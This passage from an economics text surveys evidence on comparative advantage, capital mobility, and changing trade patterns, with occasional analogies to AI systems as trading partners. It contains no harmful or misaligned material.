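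Macmillan's *Testing the Heckscher-Ohlin Model*, part of an economics textbook, lists possible explanations for the Leontief paradox. Leontief did not separate skilled from unskilled labour, he left out land, his data came from 1947, only two years after the war, and trade was not free. In 1980 Edward Leamer objected to Leontief's comparison of exports with imports. The United States was a net exporter of both capital and labour services in 1947, and Leamer showed that the capital intensity of such a country's trade should be compared with that of its consumption. On that comparison US trade was capital-intensive, and the paradox disappeared.

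The simple theory still predicted poorly when economists tested it with better data. In 1987 Bowen, Leamer and Sveikauskas tested it on 27 countries and 12 factors of production. It correctly predicted whether a country was a net exporter or importer of a factor in 61 per cent of cases, compared with 50 per cent for a coin toss. In 1995 Daniel Trefler, using 33 countries and nine factors, found it right only half the time. He also found that countries traded far fewer factor services than the theory predicted, a shortfall he called "missing trade". The variance of measured factor trade was about 3 per cent of the predicted variance.

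Estevadeordal and Taylor asked whether modern conditions explained the theory's poor results, and applied the same tests to data from Ohlin's own time. Trade barriers were lower then, and land was more unevenly distributed between countries, which should have favoured the theory. They found some support for it but also many of the same problems.

In 2001, Davis and Weinstein accounted for most of the missing trade by dropping assumptions one at a time. They used data on capital and labour for ten rich countries and the rest of the world. They let productivity differ between countries, and let countries with more capital use more of it per worker within the same industry, which leaves less surplus capital to export. Finally, they allowed for goods and services that do not cross borders, and for the cost of trading those that do.

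| | Direction of trade predicted correctly | Measured factor trade as a share of predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Simple theory | 32% | About 0% |
| With all the changes | 91% | 82% |

Factor supplies evidently influence trade. But Davis and Weinstein achieved this fit by estimating each country's production methods and trade costs from data. Someone who knew only how much capital and labour each country had could not have forecast trade nearly as well.

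Nineteenth-century Japan fits the theory better than modern economies do. Bernhofen and Brown used wages, rents and the cost of capital from before Japan opened to trade in 1859 to judge which factors were scarce. In every year from 1865 to 1876, the factors used to produce Japan's imports and exports matched the prediction. Through the goods it traded, Japan in effect imported scarce land and exported abundant labour.

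### Trade in similar goods

Rich countries with similar technology and workforces trade heavily with one another, often in the same kinds of goods, as France and Germany do when they sell each other cars. Comparative advantage comes from differences between countries, so one might instead expect the most different countries to trade the most.

In 1980 Paul Krugman explained such trade without comparative advantage. He assumed that each product has a fixed cost, so making more of it lowers the average cost, and that buyers like variety. Suppose designing a car model and running its factory takes 1,000 workers however many cars the factory makes, and each additional worker makes ten cars a year. Suppose also that two identical countries have 100,000 car workers each.

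| | Models a buyer can choose from | Cars made in each country |
|---|---|---|
| No trade, each country makes 20 models | 20 | 800,000 |
| No trade, each country makes 40 models | 40 | 600,000 |
| Trade, each country makes 20 different models | 40 | 800,000 |

With trade, buyers get all 40 models without giving up a quarter of the cars. Before trade, neither country can make any model at a lower opportunity cost than the other, so comparative advantage gives them no reason to trade and doesn't predict which country will make which model.

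Krugman also showed that when transport is expensive, firms prefer to produce where most of their customers are. A country can therefore export the goods its own people buy most. Under constant returns, strong home demand would instead tend to make the country import more of those goods. Training an AI model is also a large fixed cost, so the same reasoning may matter for AI. Two equally able developers could each specialise in a different kind of model, and which kind each one makes may depend on who started first.

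Comparative advantage can also explain the two-way trade that Krugman describes. In 1995 Donald Davis showed that small differences in technology between very similar goods can produce it, even with constant returns and no taste for variety. Trade statistics also group quite different products under one heading, such as a finished car and a cheaper model built for another market. Krugman's explanation and comparative advantage are probably each right for some goods, but we can't tell which applies by measuring how much two-way trade there is.

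### Size, distance and the Eaton–Kortum model

Economists can predict how much two countries trade much better than they can predict what they trade. The formula resembles Newton's law of gravity:

trade between two countries = G × (income of one × income of the other) / distance,

where G is a constant estimated from data. The Dutch economist Jan Tinbergen popularised it in 1962. In 2008 Disdier and Head collected 1,467 estimates of the effect of distance and found that trade falls, on average, by about 0.9 per cent when distance grows by 1 per cent. Two countries that are twice as far apart as another pair, but otherwise the same, therefore trade a little more than half as much.

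Ricardo's example leaves out the size of economies and the distance between them, both of which affect how much countries trade. A large economy has more to sell and more money to spend. Distance makes goods more expensive to deliver, and it may also reduce trade because people know less about distant suppliers.

Eaton and Kortum's 2002 version of his model includes them. A country's productivity in each good is partly random in their model, and buyers everywhere choose the cheapest supplier after counting the cost of delivery. The share of its spending that a country gives to a particular supplier is then

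T × (c × d)^(−θ), divided by the sum of the same expression for all suppliers.

T measures the supplier's general productivity, c is its production cost, including wages, and d is the factor by which delivery raises the price. θ measures how similar a country's productivity is across goods. When productivity varies widely, θ is low, and comparative advantage is strong enough to overcome long distances. As θ rises, buyers switch suppliers over smaller differences in cost.

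Eaton and Kortum fitted the model to 1990 data on trade in manufactures between 19 rich countries. Their main estimate of θ was 8.28, so a 10 per cent rise in a supplier's costs reduces its sales relative to its rivals' by about 55 per cent. Later estimates of θ are nearer to 4, which implies a fall of about 32 per cent. In an earlier version of the paper, Eaton and Kortum wrote that the model best described manufactures traded between industrial countries.

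The model also makes it easy to calculate the gain from trade. In its simplest form, trade multiplies a country's real income by

(share of spending on its own goods)^(−1/θ).

Eaton and Kortum's full calculation implied that a return to autarky in manufactures would reduce real income by about 0.2 per cent in Japan and about 10 per cent in Belgium. The formula is less accurate for nineteenth-century Japan. Imports were almost 4 per cent of national income by the mid-1870s. If the other 96 per cent of spending went on Japanese goods, the formula gives a gain from trade of 1 per cent when θ is 4. Bernhofen and Brown put the actual gain at about 7 per cent. Some of the difference may come from woollens and muskets, because the formula makes no special allowance for goods a country can't produce at all.

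The Eaton–Kortum model led to what Costinot and Donaldson (2017), in *Old Idea, New Insights*, call a Ricardian revival in trade economics. But the model's success in predicting trade volumes is weak evidence for comparative advantage in particular. Arkolakis, Costinot and Rodríguez-Clare (2012) showed that a version of Krugman's model gives the same kind of gravity equation and the same formula for the gains from trade. Economists also estimate θ and the trade costs from observed prices and trade, so a good fit comes partly from the estimation itself.

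Costinot, Donaldson and Komunjer (2012) tried to measure how much comparative advantage matters. They derived a productivity test from a model with many countries, which answers one of the objections to MacDougall, and found that exports respond strongly to productivity. But they also estimated that if countries no longer differed in which industries they were relatively good at, the gains from trade would fall by only about 5 per cent on average. In their model, most of the gain comes from specialisation within industries.

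Nathan Nunn (2007) studied court quality as a source of comparative advantage. Makers of cars and aircraft depend on custom parts, and suppliers will not risk investing in these if they can't enforce a contract. Flour millers don't have this problem. Nunn found that countries with better courts exported relatively more of the goods that depend on custom parts, and court quality seemed to matter more than supplies of capital and skilled labour. But according to MIT's slides, all of Nunn's variables together explained only 3 per cent of the variation left after allowing for overall differences between countries and between industries.

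### Which predictions hold up

Comparative advantage predicts the general direction of trade well when relative costs differ a lot and researchers can measure them independently of trade. Japan in 1859 met both conditions, and Britain and the United States in 1937 roughly met them. When relative costs are similar, comparative advantage predicts much less well which country will export a particular good. It also cannot predict the amount of trade without information about the countries' sizes, the distance between them and trade costs.

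Even models that include all of these can forecast trade badly. In 2005 Timothy Kehoe compared economists' predictions about the 1994 North American Free Trade Agreement with what happened. The most prominent models had drastically underestimated how much trade would grow.

In trade between people and AI, the counterpart of Japan's autarky prices might be the prices from before AI could do a given kind of work. Deardorff's list of goods can include the services of workers and machines, so his law covers people who sell their labour as well as people who sell products. If its conditions held, people would on average buy from AI what used to be relatively expensive and sell what used to be relatively cheap. A forecaster could use this to guess which kinds of work people are likely to go on selling, but not how much of that work they would sell, since the law holds whether they sell a great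 deal or almost nothing.

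## When capital can move across borders

Comparative advantage determines who makes what only if workers and capital stay in their own country, as Ricardo pointed out. In the chapter *On Foreign Trade*, he wrote that English capitalists, and consumers in both countries, would do better if Portugal made both the wine and the cloth, which would require England's clothmaking capital and labour to move there. He thought that capital moves quickly within one country, so if profits were higher in Yorkshire than in London, it would move to Yorkshire until they were equal. But he expected it to stay out of Holland or Russia, because owners fear for property they can't watch over and dislike living under unfamiliar laws. He added that he would be sorry to see those feelings weaken.

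The barriers to moving capital abroad did weaken. Jones (2005), in *Aspects of Globalization*, notes that over a century earlier England and France were sending capital to the United States, Canada and Russia on a scale rarely seen since.

### Ricardo's example when everyone can move

Suppose England and Portugal each want one lot of cloth and one lot of wine, as before, and English workers who move to Portugal produce as much there as Portuguese workers do.

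| Arrangement | Man-years needed for two lots of each good |
|---|---|
| No trade | 390 |
| Trade, with all workers staying at home | 360 |
| All production in Portugal | 340 |

Trade saves 30 man-years, and free movement saves 50. The extra 20 come from making the cloth in Portugal, where each lot takes 90 men instead of the 100 it takes in England.

English cloth takes more labour to make than Portuguese cloth, but it sells in Portugal because English wages are lower. If workers can move, English employers have to match the Portuguese wage or lose their staff. At equal wages, English cloth costs more because it takes 100 men to make rather than Portugal's 90, so the English cloth industry closes. Absolute advantage then determines where goods are produced. Some production would probably stay in England, because land cannot move and Portugal's fields would become crowded.

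The outcome is different if capital can leave but workers can't. According to AIER, an American research institute, the economist Paul Craig Roberts and the American senator Chuck Schumer argued in 2004 that the case for free trade no longer holds now that capital crosses borders so easily. In *Does Factor Mobility Nullify the Principle of Comparative Advantage?* (Cafe Hayek, 2018), the economist Donald Boudreaux calls Roberts's argument mistaken.

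In Ricardo's example, Boudreaux seems to be right about the principle, but English workers could still have reason to worry. Suppose English capital leaves, and the English then need twice as many men for each good, 200 for cloth and 240 for wine. Their opportunity costs are unchanged, so they still have a comparative advantage in cloth and still gain from trade. But even if the Portuguese become no more productive, the English wage must now lie between 33 and 45 per cent of the Portuguese wage, instead of between 67 and 90 per cent. Trade leaves English workers no worse off than they would be without trade once the capital has gone, but it doesn't make up for the loss of the capital. The owners who moved it earn more abroad.

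### When some inputs move and others stay

Most economies use some inputs that can move across borders and some that can't. In *Comparative and Absolute Advantage* (1980), the American economist Ronald Jones works out how both kinds of advantage affect what such economies produce. He assumes that one good needs only local labour, while the other also needs an input that firms can hire on a world market and use in any country.

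Ricardo's example can show how this works. Suppose a lot of wine now needs wine presses as well as labour, two in England and three in Portugal, and that owners rent presses to whichever country pays more. Cloth still needs only labour. The cost of a lot of wine, measured in lots of cloth, is then

(labour for wine / labour for cloth) + presses needed × rent of a press.

The labour part is 1.2 in England and 0.89 in Portugal, the same opportunity costs as before.

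| Rent of a press (in lots of cloth) | Cost of wine in England | Cost of wine in Portugal | Cheaper producer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.20 | 0.89 | Portugal |
| 0.1 | 1.40 | 1.19 | Portugal |
| 0.5 | 2.20 | 2.39 | England |
| 1 | 3.20 | 3.89 | England |

When presses are cheap to rent, labour costs matter most, and Portugal makes the wine because of its comparative advantage. Once the rent passes about 0.31, England makes wine more cheaply because it uses fewer presses, even though neither country's skills or technology have changed. Jones points out that if only goods could cross borders, a change in prices could never make the two countries swap industries like this.

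Jones (2000), in *Private Interests and Government Policy in a Global World*, uses the same model to compare changes in a country's productivity. If Portuguese workers became half as productive at making both wine and cloth, their wages would halve and wine would still cost 1.19 lots of cloth at a rent of 0.1. But if Portugal needed six presses for each lot of wine instead of three, its wine would cost 1.49 lots and England would take over wine production. Lower wages can make up for unproductive workers because the workers can't move abroad, but the owner of a press can move it abroad and so won't accept a lower rent in Portugal.

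Taxes work the same way. A 50 per cent tax on all Portuguese incomes would force winemakers to offer press owners twice the rent, so that the owners still received the world rate after tax. Portugal would lose its wine industry, just as it would if its winemakers needed six presses. Workers would pay the tax too, but they could not move abroad to avoid it, so the tax on wages alone would not change what Portugal produces.

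A country can even lose an industry by getting better at supplying the mobile input. In one of Jones's cases, a country that used to import the input learns to make it cheaply. Wages there rise so much that the industry using the input can no longer afford local workers and moves to the other country.

Jones concludes that trade theory needs a doctrine of "relative attractiveness" alongside comparative advantage. Every country can find something to export, but it may attract none of the industries that depend on mobile inputs. Whether it attracts them depends on its taxes, laws and public services as well as on how well it uses those inputs.

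### Whether moving capital replaces trade

If a capital-poor country can borrow machines, it may not need to import what the machines make. According to Samuelson (1948), Ohlin had argued that trade in goods partly substitutes for moving labour and capital. In 1957 the economist Robert Mundell showed that moving capital can also substitute for trade in goods.

Mundell used the Heckscher–Ohlin theory, in which countries trade because they have different supplies of labour and capital. Suppose a country with little capital imports steel, which takes a lot of capital to make, and then puts a tariff on it. Steel becomes more expensive there, so local steelmaking expands and the return on capital rises. Foreign capital moves in until the return is the same in both countries. The country now makes its own steel as cheaply as it used to import it, and the trade in steel stops. Politicians have used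 the idea that trade and the movement of capital or labour can replace each other. During negotiations over the North American Free Trade Agreement, Mexico's president, Carlos Salinas, said, "We want to export goods, not people."

In 1983 James Markusen showed that the movement of workers and capital can increase trade when countries trade for reasons other than having different amounts of each. Schiff (2007), in *Substitution in Markusen's Classic Trade and Factor Movement Complementarity Models*, describes one of his cases. Two countries have the same amounts of labour and capital, but one has better technology for making a labour-intensive good. It exports that good, and the industry's demand for labour raises wages above those in the other country. If workers and capital can move, workers move in and capital moves out. Each country then has more of the input its export industry needs,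 so both export more. Markusen and Svensson, in *Trade in Goods and Factors with International Differences in Technology*, reach a similar result in a more general model.

Schiff finds that in Markusen's case, the effect of moving workers and capital on trade depends on tariffs. When tariffs are low, the movement increases trade. A high enough tariff on labour-intensive imports raises wages in the protected country above those in the exporting country. Workers then move the other way, into the protected industry, and trade shrinks.

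In theory, therefore, mobile capital can make trade either more or less important, depending on why the countries were trading in the first place and on the policies governments apply at the border.

### Why so little capital goes to poor countries

All these models assume that capital goes wherever it earns most. In 1990 the economist Robert Lucas asked why, in that case, so little of it flows from rich countries to poor ones.

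An American worker produced about 15 times as much as an Indian worker. Lucas first supposed that the whole difference came from Americans having more capital to work with. He used a standard formula,

output per worker = A × (capital per worker)^0.4,

where A is the level of technology. Each extra machine adds less than the last, so a machine should earn more in India, where workers have few of them. The formula implies that the return on capital in India was 15^1.5, or about 58, times the American return. With a gap anything like that, nobody should have been investing in rich countries at all.

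The formula also implies that an American worker used about 870 times as much capital as an Indian one. That is not believable, so something other than capital must explain most of the difference in output. Lucas tried adjusting for skill in two ways.

| What the calculation allows for | Return on capital in India (US = 1) |
|---|---|
| Capital only | 58 |
| One American worker has the skills of five Indian workers | 5 |
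| Skilled workers also make the people around them more productive | About 1 |

The last adjustment removes the puzzle only if the benefits of working near skilled people stop at the national border. Lucas also considered the risk that a poor country's government would refuse to repay foreign lenders, since no court can easily force it to.

Laura Alfaro, Sebnem Kalemli-Ozcan and Vadym Volosovych (2008) tested these explanations and found that the quality of a country's institutions, such as its courts and its protection against expropriation, was the leading explanation for how much foreign capital it received between 1970 and 2000. They estimated that Peru would receive about four times as much if its institutions were as good as Australia's.

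Francesco Caselli and James Feyrer (2007) questioned whether capital earned more in poor countries. A simple calculation put its return at about 27 per cent a year in poor countries and 11 per cent in rich ones. But part of the income that statisticians credit to capital comes from land and natural resources, which matter more in poor countries. Machines also cost more there relative to the goods they produce. After correcting for both, they put the return at about 7 per cent in poor countries and 8 per cent in rich ones. If they are right, investors had little reason to move more capital to poor countries.

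Even rich countries seem to invest most of their savings at home. In 1980 Martin Feldstein and Charles Horioka compared 16 of them and found that each extra dollar of saving went with about 89 cents of extra domestic investment. If capital were perfectly mobile, one might expect the extra saving to spread across all 16. The correlation doesn't prove that capital is immobile, since fast growth, for example, can raise both saving and investment.

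### Fast growth and foreign capital

Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas and Olivier Jeanne (2013) studied 68 developing countries between 1980 and 2000 and found that those whose productivity grew faster tended to attract less foreign capital. The standard growth model predicts the opposite, because a country where productivity is rising fast should be a good place to invest. South Korea grew very quickly with almost no net inflow over the period, while Madagascar received a great deal of foreign capital although its productivity fell.

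Fast-growing countries did invest more, as the theory predicts. They financed the investment with their own savings, which rose even faster. Explanations that concern only investment, such as poor protection for foreign owners, are therefore incomplete because they leave out saving.

Governments are part of the explanation. In 2014 Alfaro, Kalemli-Ozcan and Volosovych separated private capital from money that moved between governments, such as aid and the foreign reserves that central banks accumulate. They found that private capital tended to go to countries with faster productivity growth, and that the puzzling pattern came from the official flows. The distinction matters for comparisons with AI because private companies own most of the world's AI chips.

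Pol Antràs and Ricardo Caballero (2009) examined how a weak financial system can push capital out of a country that has little of it. When lenders can't make borrowers repay, industries that need outside finance stay small, and more of the country's savings goes into other industries. Without trade, the goods those other industries make become plentiful and cheap at home, so capital earns little and its owners send it abroad. If the country opens to trade, it can export those goods at a better price. The return on capital then rises, and more capital stays or comes in from abroad. In this model, unlike Mundell's, trade attracts capital to poor countries, and a tariff would drive it away.

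### Why firms produce abroad

Much international investment comes from companies that build or buy plants abroad, often in other rich countries, rather than from lenders seeking a higher return. These companies could instead export from home or license a local firm to make their products.

Suppose freight and tariffs add $5 to the cost of each unit a company exports to a country. A plant there would avoid that expense but cost an extra $2 million a year to run, so it pays for itself if the company sells more than 400,000 units a year in that country. Lael Brainard (1997) found that American companies relied more on foreign plants rather than exports when freight and tariffs were high, and less when small factories were inefficient. Elhanan Helpman, Marc Melitz and Stephen Yeaple (2004) added that the most productive firms tend to produce abroad, because they sell enough to cover the cost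 of a second plant. They estimated that American multinationals were about 15 per cent more productive than firms that only exported.

Licensing would also save the company the cost of the plant. But the company would have to teach the licensee how to make the product, and the licensee could keep using that knowledge after the contract ended. AI developers face the same risk when customers use a model's answers to train a competitor. Because of this risk, companies tend to keep production to themselves when their main advantage is know-how that a contract can't protect. When a multinational expands abroad, it mostly moves this know-how, which it can use in a new plant while still using it in the old one.

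A company can also keep some stages of production at home and move others abroad. Ikea, for example, long combined design in Sweden with furniture making in Poland. In *Aspects of Globalization*, Jones describes a trade-off in which splitting production between places adds a fixed cost of coordination but lowers the cost of each unit. As calls and data transfer have become cheaper, more companies have found the fixed cost worth paying. Between 1990 and 2000, world output grew by 3.7 per cent a year, trade by 6.5 per cent and trade in parts and components by 9.1 per cent.

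Cheap communication has also let some workers compete abroad without leaving home. For example, American hospitals have sent X-rays for analysis to doctors in India, who could not easily move to the United States.

### Compute as the input that moves

Critics of the comparative advantage argument for AI compare AI with mobile capital. An AI developer can put compute wherever it earns most. It can switch chips from medical questions to engineering within minutes, or build its next data centre in another country. A trained model is even more mobile, because the developer can copy it. A person can't transfer her labour to another body and may need years to retrain.

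In Jones's model, people correspond to the workers who cannot leave, and compute corresponds to the presses. His analysis supports part of the defenders' case, because people would still have a comparative advantage in something and could sell it if their pay fell far enough. But it does not guarantee them work that also requires compute. An employer has to pay the going rent for compute however little the staff earn, which is why low pay could not make it worthwhile to hire the worker whose supervision took longer than the task.

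In Ricardo's case where all production ends up in Portugal, English workers who moved there became as productive as the Portuguese, so nothing distinguished the two groups. The parallel doesn't extend to this case, because people can use AI but can't become it. Their opportunity costs will still differ from AI's, so moving compute does not by itself end comparative advantage.

Like past investment, compute may not always go where a simple calculation puts the highest return. Lucas's first calculation implied that all new investment would go to India, because it left out skills, courts and the risk of default. Data centres depend on local conditions too, including power supplies, building permits and governments that investors trust. Some governments also restrict where chips can go, as the United States has done with exports of its most advanced AI chips to China since 2022.

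How strongly this evidence counts against mobility depends on which explanation of Lucas's puzzle is right. If weak institutions kept out capital that would have earned more in poor countries, barriers can hold back even very profitable moves for decades. By Caselli and Feyrer's figures, however, capital had already gone roughly where it earned most, and economists had misjudged the returns. A forecaster could make the same mistake about AI by looking at how well a model does a task and ignoring what else the task requires.

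The evidence concerns investment between countries, so it is much more relevant to where companies will build data centres than to which tasks the chips will do. A developer can switch a data centre from medical to engineering work without new permits or power lines, and it can serve customers in another country without moving chips there.

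## When comparative advantage changes over time

Most of the trade models described so far hold each side's relative productivity constant. In practice, workers get better at what they do most, rivals copy them, and governments build up industries. Any of these can change who has a comparative advantage in what. A country that gained a lot from trade may gain much less after such a change.

### Learning by doing

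Economists use the term "learning by doing" for improvement through practice. During the Second World War, American shipyards built many Liberty ships, a standard cargo vessel. *Dynamic Comparative Advantage and the Welfare Effects of Trade* (Redding, 1999) cites evidence from 14 of these yards that the labour needed for a ship fell by 12 to 24 per cent each time the total number built doubled.

Suppose the fall is 20 per cent, and that England and Portugal would each need the same labour for their first ship.

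| Ships a country has built | Labour needed per ship (first ship = 100) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100 |
| 10 | 48 |
| 100 | 23 |
| 1,000 | 11 |

If Portugal has built 100 ships and England 10, English yards need about twice as much labour per ship. They can compete only if English wages are less than 48 per cent of Portuguese wages. If English wages are higher than that, buyers order from Portugal and Portuguese yards get all the practice. By the time Portugal has built 1,000 ships, English wages would have to be below 23 per cent. The two countries began with equal ability, so Portugal's advantage comes entirely from having started earlier.

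In *The Narrow Moving Band, the Dutch Disease, and the Competitive Consequences of Mrs. Thatcher*, Krugman (1987) built a trade model in which a country's productivity in each industry depends on how much it has produced in that industry in the past, so trade strengthens the differences that caused it. Temporary events can then have permanent effects. For example, an oil boom may raise wages enough to drive some industries abroad, and they may not come back when the oil runs out, because foreign firms will have had years of practice.

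This kind of lock-in happens only if most of the learning stays inside the country. If English yards learned as much from Portuguese ships as Portuguese yards did, Portugal would have no lead. A new technique can break the lock-in. The leader, with its long experience of the old technique, may see little reason to adopt one that works less well at first. A country with low wages and no experience has less to lose by trying it, and overtakes the leader if the technique turns out to be better.

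### When today's advantage lowers growth

If practice raises productivity, a country that specialises in what it does relatively well today may give up the chance to become good at something more valuable. Redding shows when this makes free trade worse than no trade.

Suppose two countries of equal size each spend half their income on textiles and half on electronics. The home country has a comparative advantage in textiles. If all its workers made textiles, its productivity in textiles would grow by 1 per cent a year. If they all made electronics, its productivity in electronics would grow by 6 per cent a year. The other country's productivity in electronics would grow by only 1 per cent a year even if all its workers made electronics.

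Without trade, half of the home country's workers are in each industry, so productivity grows by 0.5 per cent in textiles and 3 per cent in electronics, an average of 1.75 per cent. With trade, the home country makes only textiles and imports electronics. It gets 1 per cent growth from its own textiles and 1 per cent from the other country's electronics, so its average growth is 1 per cent. Suppose trade also immediately raises its income by 10 per cent.

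| Year | Home income without trade | Home income with trade |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 110 |
| 10 | 119 | 122 |
| 20 | 141 | 134 |
| 40 | 200 | 164 |

Trade leaves people better off for about 13 years and worse off from then on. Anyone who discounts future income by less than about 9 per cent a year would prefer no trade.

In Redding's model, trade lowers the home country's growth if

s × a + f < (1 − s) × b,

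where s is the share of spending on textiles. The home country's productivity would grow at rate a if all its workers made textiles and at rate b if they all made electronics, and f is the other country's growth rate when all its workers make electronics. In the example, the left side is 1.5 per cent and the right side is 3 per cent. If the other country learned as fast as the home country, f would be 6 per cent and trade would double the home country's growth, from 1.75 to 3.5 per cent, because imported electronics would get cheaper so quickly. Trade therefore does long-run harm only when it moves an industry to a country that learns more slowly.

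Private firms may not prevent this harm. Redding assumes that what one firm learns soon spreads to the whole national industry, so no firm has a reason to bear the early losses for everyone else. A government could subsidise electronics until the country had a comparative advantage in them and then stop. But it would have to know how fast both countries could learn in both industries, and firms would lobby for the subsidy whether or not they deserved it.

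### When a trading partner catches up

A country can also lose because its trading partner becomes more productive. In *Where Ricardo and Mill Rebut and Confirm Arguments of Mainstream Economists Supporting Globalization*, Samuelson (2004) criticised economists who told the public that a rich country's gains from trade must outweigh its losses. His example has two goods, here called machines and clothing.

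| | Workers | Machines per worker | Clothing per worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 100 | 2 | 0.5 |
| China | 1,000 | 0.05 | 0.2 |

In Samuelson's model, people in every country spend half their income on each of two goods. He measures a country's real income by multiplying the amounts of the two goods it consumes and taking the square root.

Without trade, half of the American workers make 100 machines and the other half make 25 units of clothing. Their income is the square root of 100 × 25, which is 50, or 0.5 per person. With trade, the United States makes 200 machines, China makes 200 units of clothing, and each country swaps half its output for half of the other's. Americans now have 100 of each good, or 1.0 per person, so trade doubles their income. It also doubles Chinese income, from 0.05 to 0.1 per person.

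If Chinese workers become four times as good at making clothing, which they already export, clothing gets cheaper and American income doubles again, to 2.0. But if they become 16 times as good at making machines, they can make 0.8 machines or 0.2 units of clothing each. China then gives up four machines for each unit of clothing it makes, the same as the United States, so trade stops. American income returns to 0.5, even though American workers are as productive as before, while Chinese income has doubled to 0.2.

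Samuelson chose an extreme case. The same numbers also show what happens if China improves by less, or by more.

| Chinese productivity in machines (start = 1) | American income per person | What the United States exports |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | 1.00 | Machines |
| 8 | 0.71 | Machines |
| 16 | 0.50 | Nothing |
| 32 | 0.71 | Clothing |
| 64 | 1.00 | Clothing |

The first fourfold improvement makes no difference to Americans, because Chinese workers still earn more by making clothing. After that, some of them switch to machines, clothing becomes scarcer, and Americans have to pay more for it. When China has become 16 times as good at making machines, its opportunity costs match America's. If it improves further, it gains a comparative advantage in machines, and Americans start to sell it clothing. By the last row, Americans have recovered everything they lost. Their income is lowest when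 the two countries' opportunity costs are most alike, but it never falls below what they would earn without trade.

Samuelson's appendix gives a three-good example that he considered more realistic. At first, America and China each make the third good for themselves. China then doubles its productivity in that good and takes over the whole industry, which reduces American income by about 21 per cent. By Samuelson's measure, this removes a little over half of America's gain from trade and leaves its income about 26 per cent higher than it would be without trade.

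Samuelson did not think this justified tariffs. He warned that a democracy trying to defend itself against such losses often does itself more harm. He granted that American living standards had kept rising, but claimed that competition from countries catching up had probably slowed the rise.

### What Samuelson's critics disputed

Many readers took Samuelson's article as an attack on outsourcing, meaning buying services such as call centres from abroad. He had encouraged this by mentioning a bank that moved its telephone enquiries from South Dakota to Bombay. Bhagwati, Panagariya and Srinivasan (2004) replied in *The Muddles over Outsourcing* that the public debate had confused several different things. They restricted the word to services that a customer buys at a distance from an independent foreign supplier. Outsourcing in this sense opens trade in services that countries could not trade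 before, whereas the loss Samuelson described comes from new skills abroad.

Panagariya (2005) told a US congressional commission that the kind of change Samuelson described might shrink America's gains from trade but would not eliminate them. If America withdrew from trade, it would lose the remaining gains too. In the three-good example, a ban on imports would cut American income by another fifth.

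The critics and Samuelson hardly disagreed about the arithmetic. A passage that Mankiw (2007) posted on his blog describes the article's real point as the harm the United States would suffer if changes in China led to less trade. That description fits the two-good example but not the three-good one, in which Americans lose while trade grows. The three-good case also makes it harder to separate outsourcing from the spread of skills. When Indian call centres become good enough to serve American banks, Americans can buy a new service, and they may lose an industry in which they had an advantage.

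A commenter on Econlib's *Outsourcing Mud* (2004) pointed out that the effect of a trading partner's improvement depends on which goods it gets better at making. If China became twice as good at making both machines and clothing, its relative productivity in the two goods would not change, and American income would rise from 1.0 to 1.41. This is like the earlier case in which AI workers multiply while their relative abilities stay the same.

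### Industries that a country can keep

The mathematician Ralph Gomory and the economist William Baumol studied the same conflict in industries with high start-up costs. In *Global Trade and Conflicting National Interests* (2000), they called these industries "retainable" because a country that has one can often keep it even when another country could do the work more cheaply.

Suppose an aircraft maker has fixed costs of $10 billion a year and spends another $100 million on each plane. If it sells 500 planes a year, each costs $120 million on average. A newcomer abroad with the same fixed costs might build each plane for $80 million, but if it could sell only 100 a year at first, its average cost would be $180 million. If it had the whole market, its average cost would be $100 million, less than the incumbent's, but it can't get the market without first losing billions of dollars.

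The world's industries can therefore stay divided among countries in many different ways, some of which are better for one country than for another. Gomory and Baumol found that a rich country gains when a very poor partner acquires its first few industries, because the partner then produces much more for both to buy. Beyond a certain point, each further industry the partner gains reduces the rich country's income. Samuelson cites their book as reaching findings similar to his.

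Training a leading AI model is a large fixed cost of this kind, so the argument applies well to competition between developers or between their home countries. Human workers are less protected, because a developer that has already paid for a general model can enter a new line of work at a small fraction of the original cost, whereas the aircraft maker's rival has to build everything from scratch.

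### How long export strengths last

If learning by doing and start-up costs always locked in a pattern of trade, countries would keep exporting the same things. *The Dynamics of Comparative Advantage* (Hanson, Lind and Muendler, 2018) followed 133 industries in 90 countries from 1962 to 2007. It used trade flows to estimate how strong an exporter each country was in each industry, after allowing for distance and demand in the importing countries.

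About 60 per cent of the industries in the top 5 per cent of a country's export strengths had not been in the top 5 per cent 20 years earlier. Between 1987 and 2007, the strongest export industry changed in 68 of 90 countries. China, for example, was strongest in fireworks in 1987 and in telecommunications equipment in 2007. Over the same period, precious stones replaced tea as India's strongest export industry, and furniture replaced barley as Poland's.

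Hanson and colleagues also estimate that about a third of a country's advantage or disadvantage in a typical industry disappears in ten years, which leaves less than half after 20 years. So the lock-in Krugman described is not permanent for most industries, but past success still matters a great deal. About 40 per cent of the top industries had also been at the top 20 years before, compared with the 5 per cent expected if the rankings were random.

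Turnover on this scale makes long-range forecasts unreliable. Hanson and colleagues simulated a permanent 10 per cent cut in the cost of trading the products of China's five strongest export industries in 1990. When the industries' strengths stayed fixed, as economists usually assume in such exercises, the cut raised Chinese wages and exports permanently. When the strengths changed at the estimated rate, the effect disappeared after about 15 years because China's main exports were different by then.

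Some of the turnover in exports has little to do with comparative advantage. *The Surprising Instability of Export Specializations* (Daruich, Easterly and Reshef, 2016) attributes only 20 per cent of the variation in export growth to changes in how well a country produced particular goods, and another 20 per cent to changes in trade between particular pairs of countries.

Countries' relative productivities may also be getting more alike. In *The Evolution of Comparative Advantage*, Levchenko and Zhang (2016) estimated productivity by industry in 72 countries over five decades and found that it grew faster in the industries where a country had been relatively weak. If relative productivities in manufacturing had stayed as they were in the 1960s, countries would trade more than they do. This is a milder version of Samuelson's two-good example, in which one country catches up with the other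 and they no longer have a reason to trade.

Hanson and colleagues found that countries' old advantages fade while new ones appear, and that the gap between their strong and weak industries stayed about the same for 40 years. They therefore warn against concluding that comparative advantage is disappearing. Similarly, very tall parents tend to have children shorter than themselves, yet people's heights do not become more equal with each generation. One of the two studies uses manufacturing productivity, while the other uses trade data that also cover farm goods and raw materials. Both suggest that a forecast based on what a country does relatively well today should be relied on for perhaps 20 years at most.

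### Building an advantage on purpose

In the 1960s a World Bank study advised South Korea against building a large steel mill. Korea lacked the raw materials, and its home market was small. The government built one anyway. Redding reports that it put an initial $3.6 billion into the Pohang Iron and Steel Company (POSCO), subsidised the company's capital and built its infrastructure. The mill opened in 1973. By 1985 Korean steel cost less to make than Japanese steel and about two thirds as much as American steel. By 1988 POSCO was the eleventh largest steel company in the world.

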